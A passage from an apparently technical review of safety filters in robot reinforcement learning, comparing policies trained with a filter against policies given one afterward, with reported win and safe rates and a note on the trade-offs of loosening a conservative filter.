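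The experiments in that paper used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or circle quickly inside a walled area. With a filter that simulated the fallback until the robot stopped, the robot had no violations in training over five random seeds, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered policy. It also learned the circling task faster, probably because the filter prevented crashes that would have ended many episodes. These results support the theorem, but the filter checked only one predicted path, so they don't show how much reward a policy loses when the filter has to leave room for a tube around that path.

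Other results suggest that training with a filter can help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a planner for a drifting car. With a predictive filter, training converged faster and the average reward was higher. The filter's corrections became smaller as the policy improved. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of an overly restrictive filter. On a cart balancing a pole, it removed the training term that discourages large corrections. The filter still worked, but the task policy performed worse.

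Adding a filter only after training is riskier than training with one. *Turning Safety into Competence* compares both approaches in simulated games between four-legged robots. In one game, an attacker must reach a line before time runs out, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The researchers trained policies with four standard methods for safe learning, then tested each with and without the safety filter.

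| Training method | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter added | Safe rate, no filter | Safe rate, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
| Penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |

The policy trained with the filter from the start won 78% of its games and stayed safe in 88%. Adding the filter later lowered the win rate for three of the four other methods, and for one of them it did not improve safety. In a symmetric version of the game, the late filter raised safe rates by up to 22 points but changed win rates by at most 7 points. Results varied widely between training runs, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the overall pattern is consistent. The paper attributes this pattern to policies that keep proposing actions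 the filter rejects. *FAITH* (2026) also found that task reward fell when the policy did not train through the filter.

Training with the filter matters especially when the filter is conservative, because it will intervene more often on a policy trained without it. The policy can adapt to the restrictions during training, but it can't recover reward available only outside the certified set.

A filter that visibly blocks a task is also likely to be loosened or switched off. In the maze experiment, the filter using the planner's latent state left the ball short of its goal in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the filter using the true state. An operator sees those stops but not the collisions that the filter prevented. Loosening the latent-state filter's threshold would cut its refusals of safe actions from 30% to 4%, but would raise the share of dangerous actions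 it lets through from 2% to 20%. Changing its input to the latent state trained for safety nearly halved the refusals while still letting through 2% of dangerous actions.
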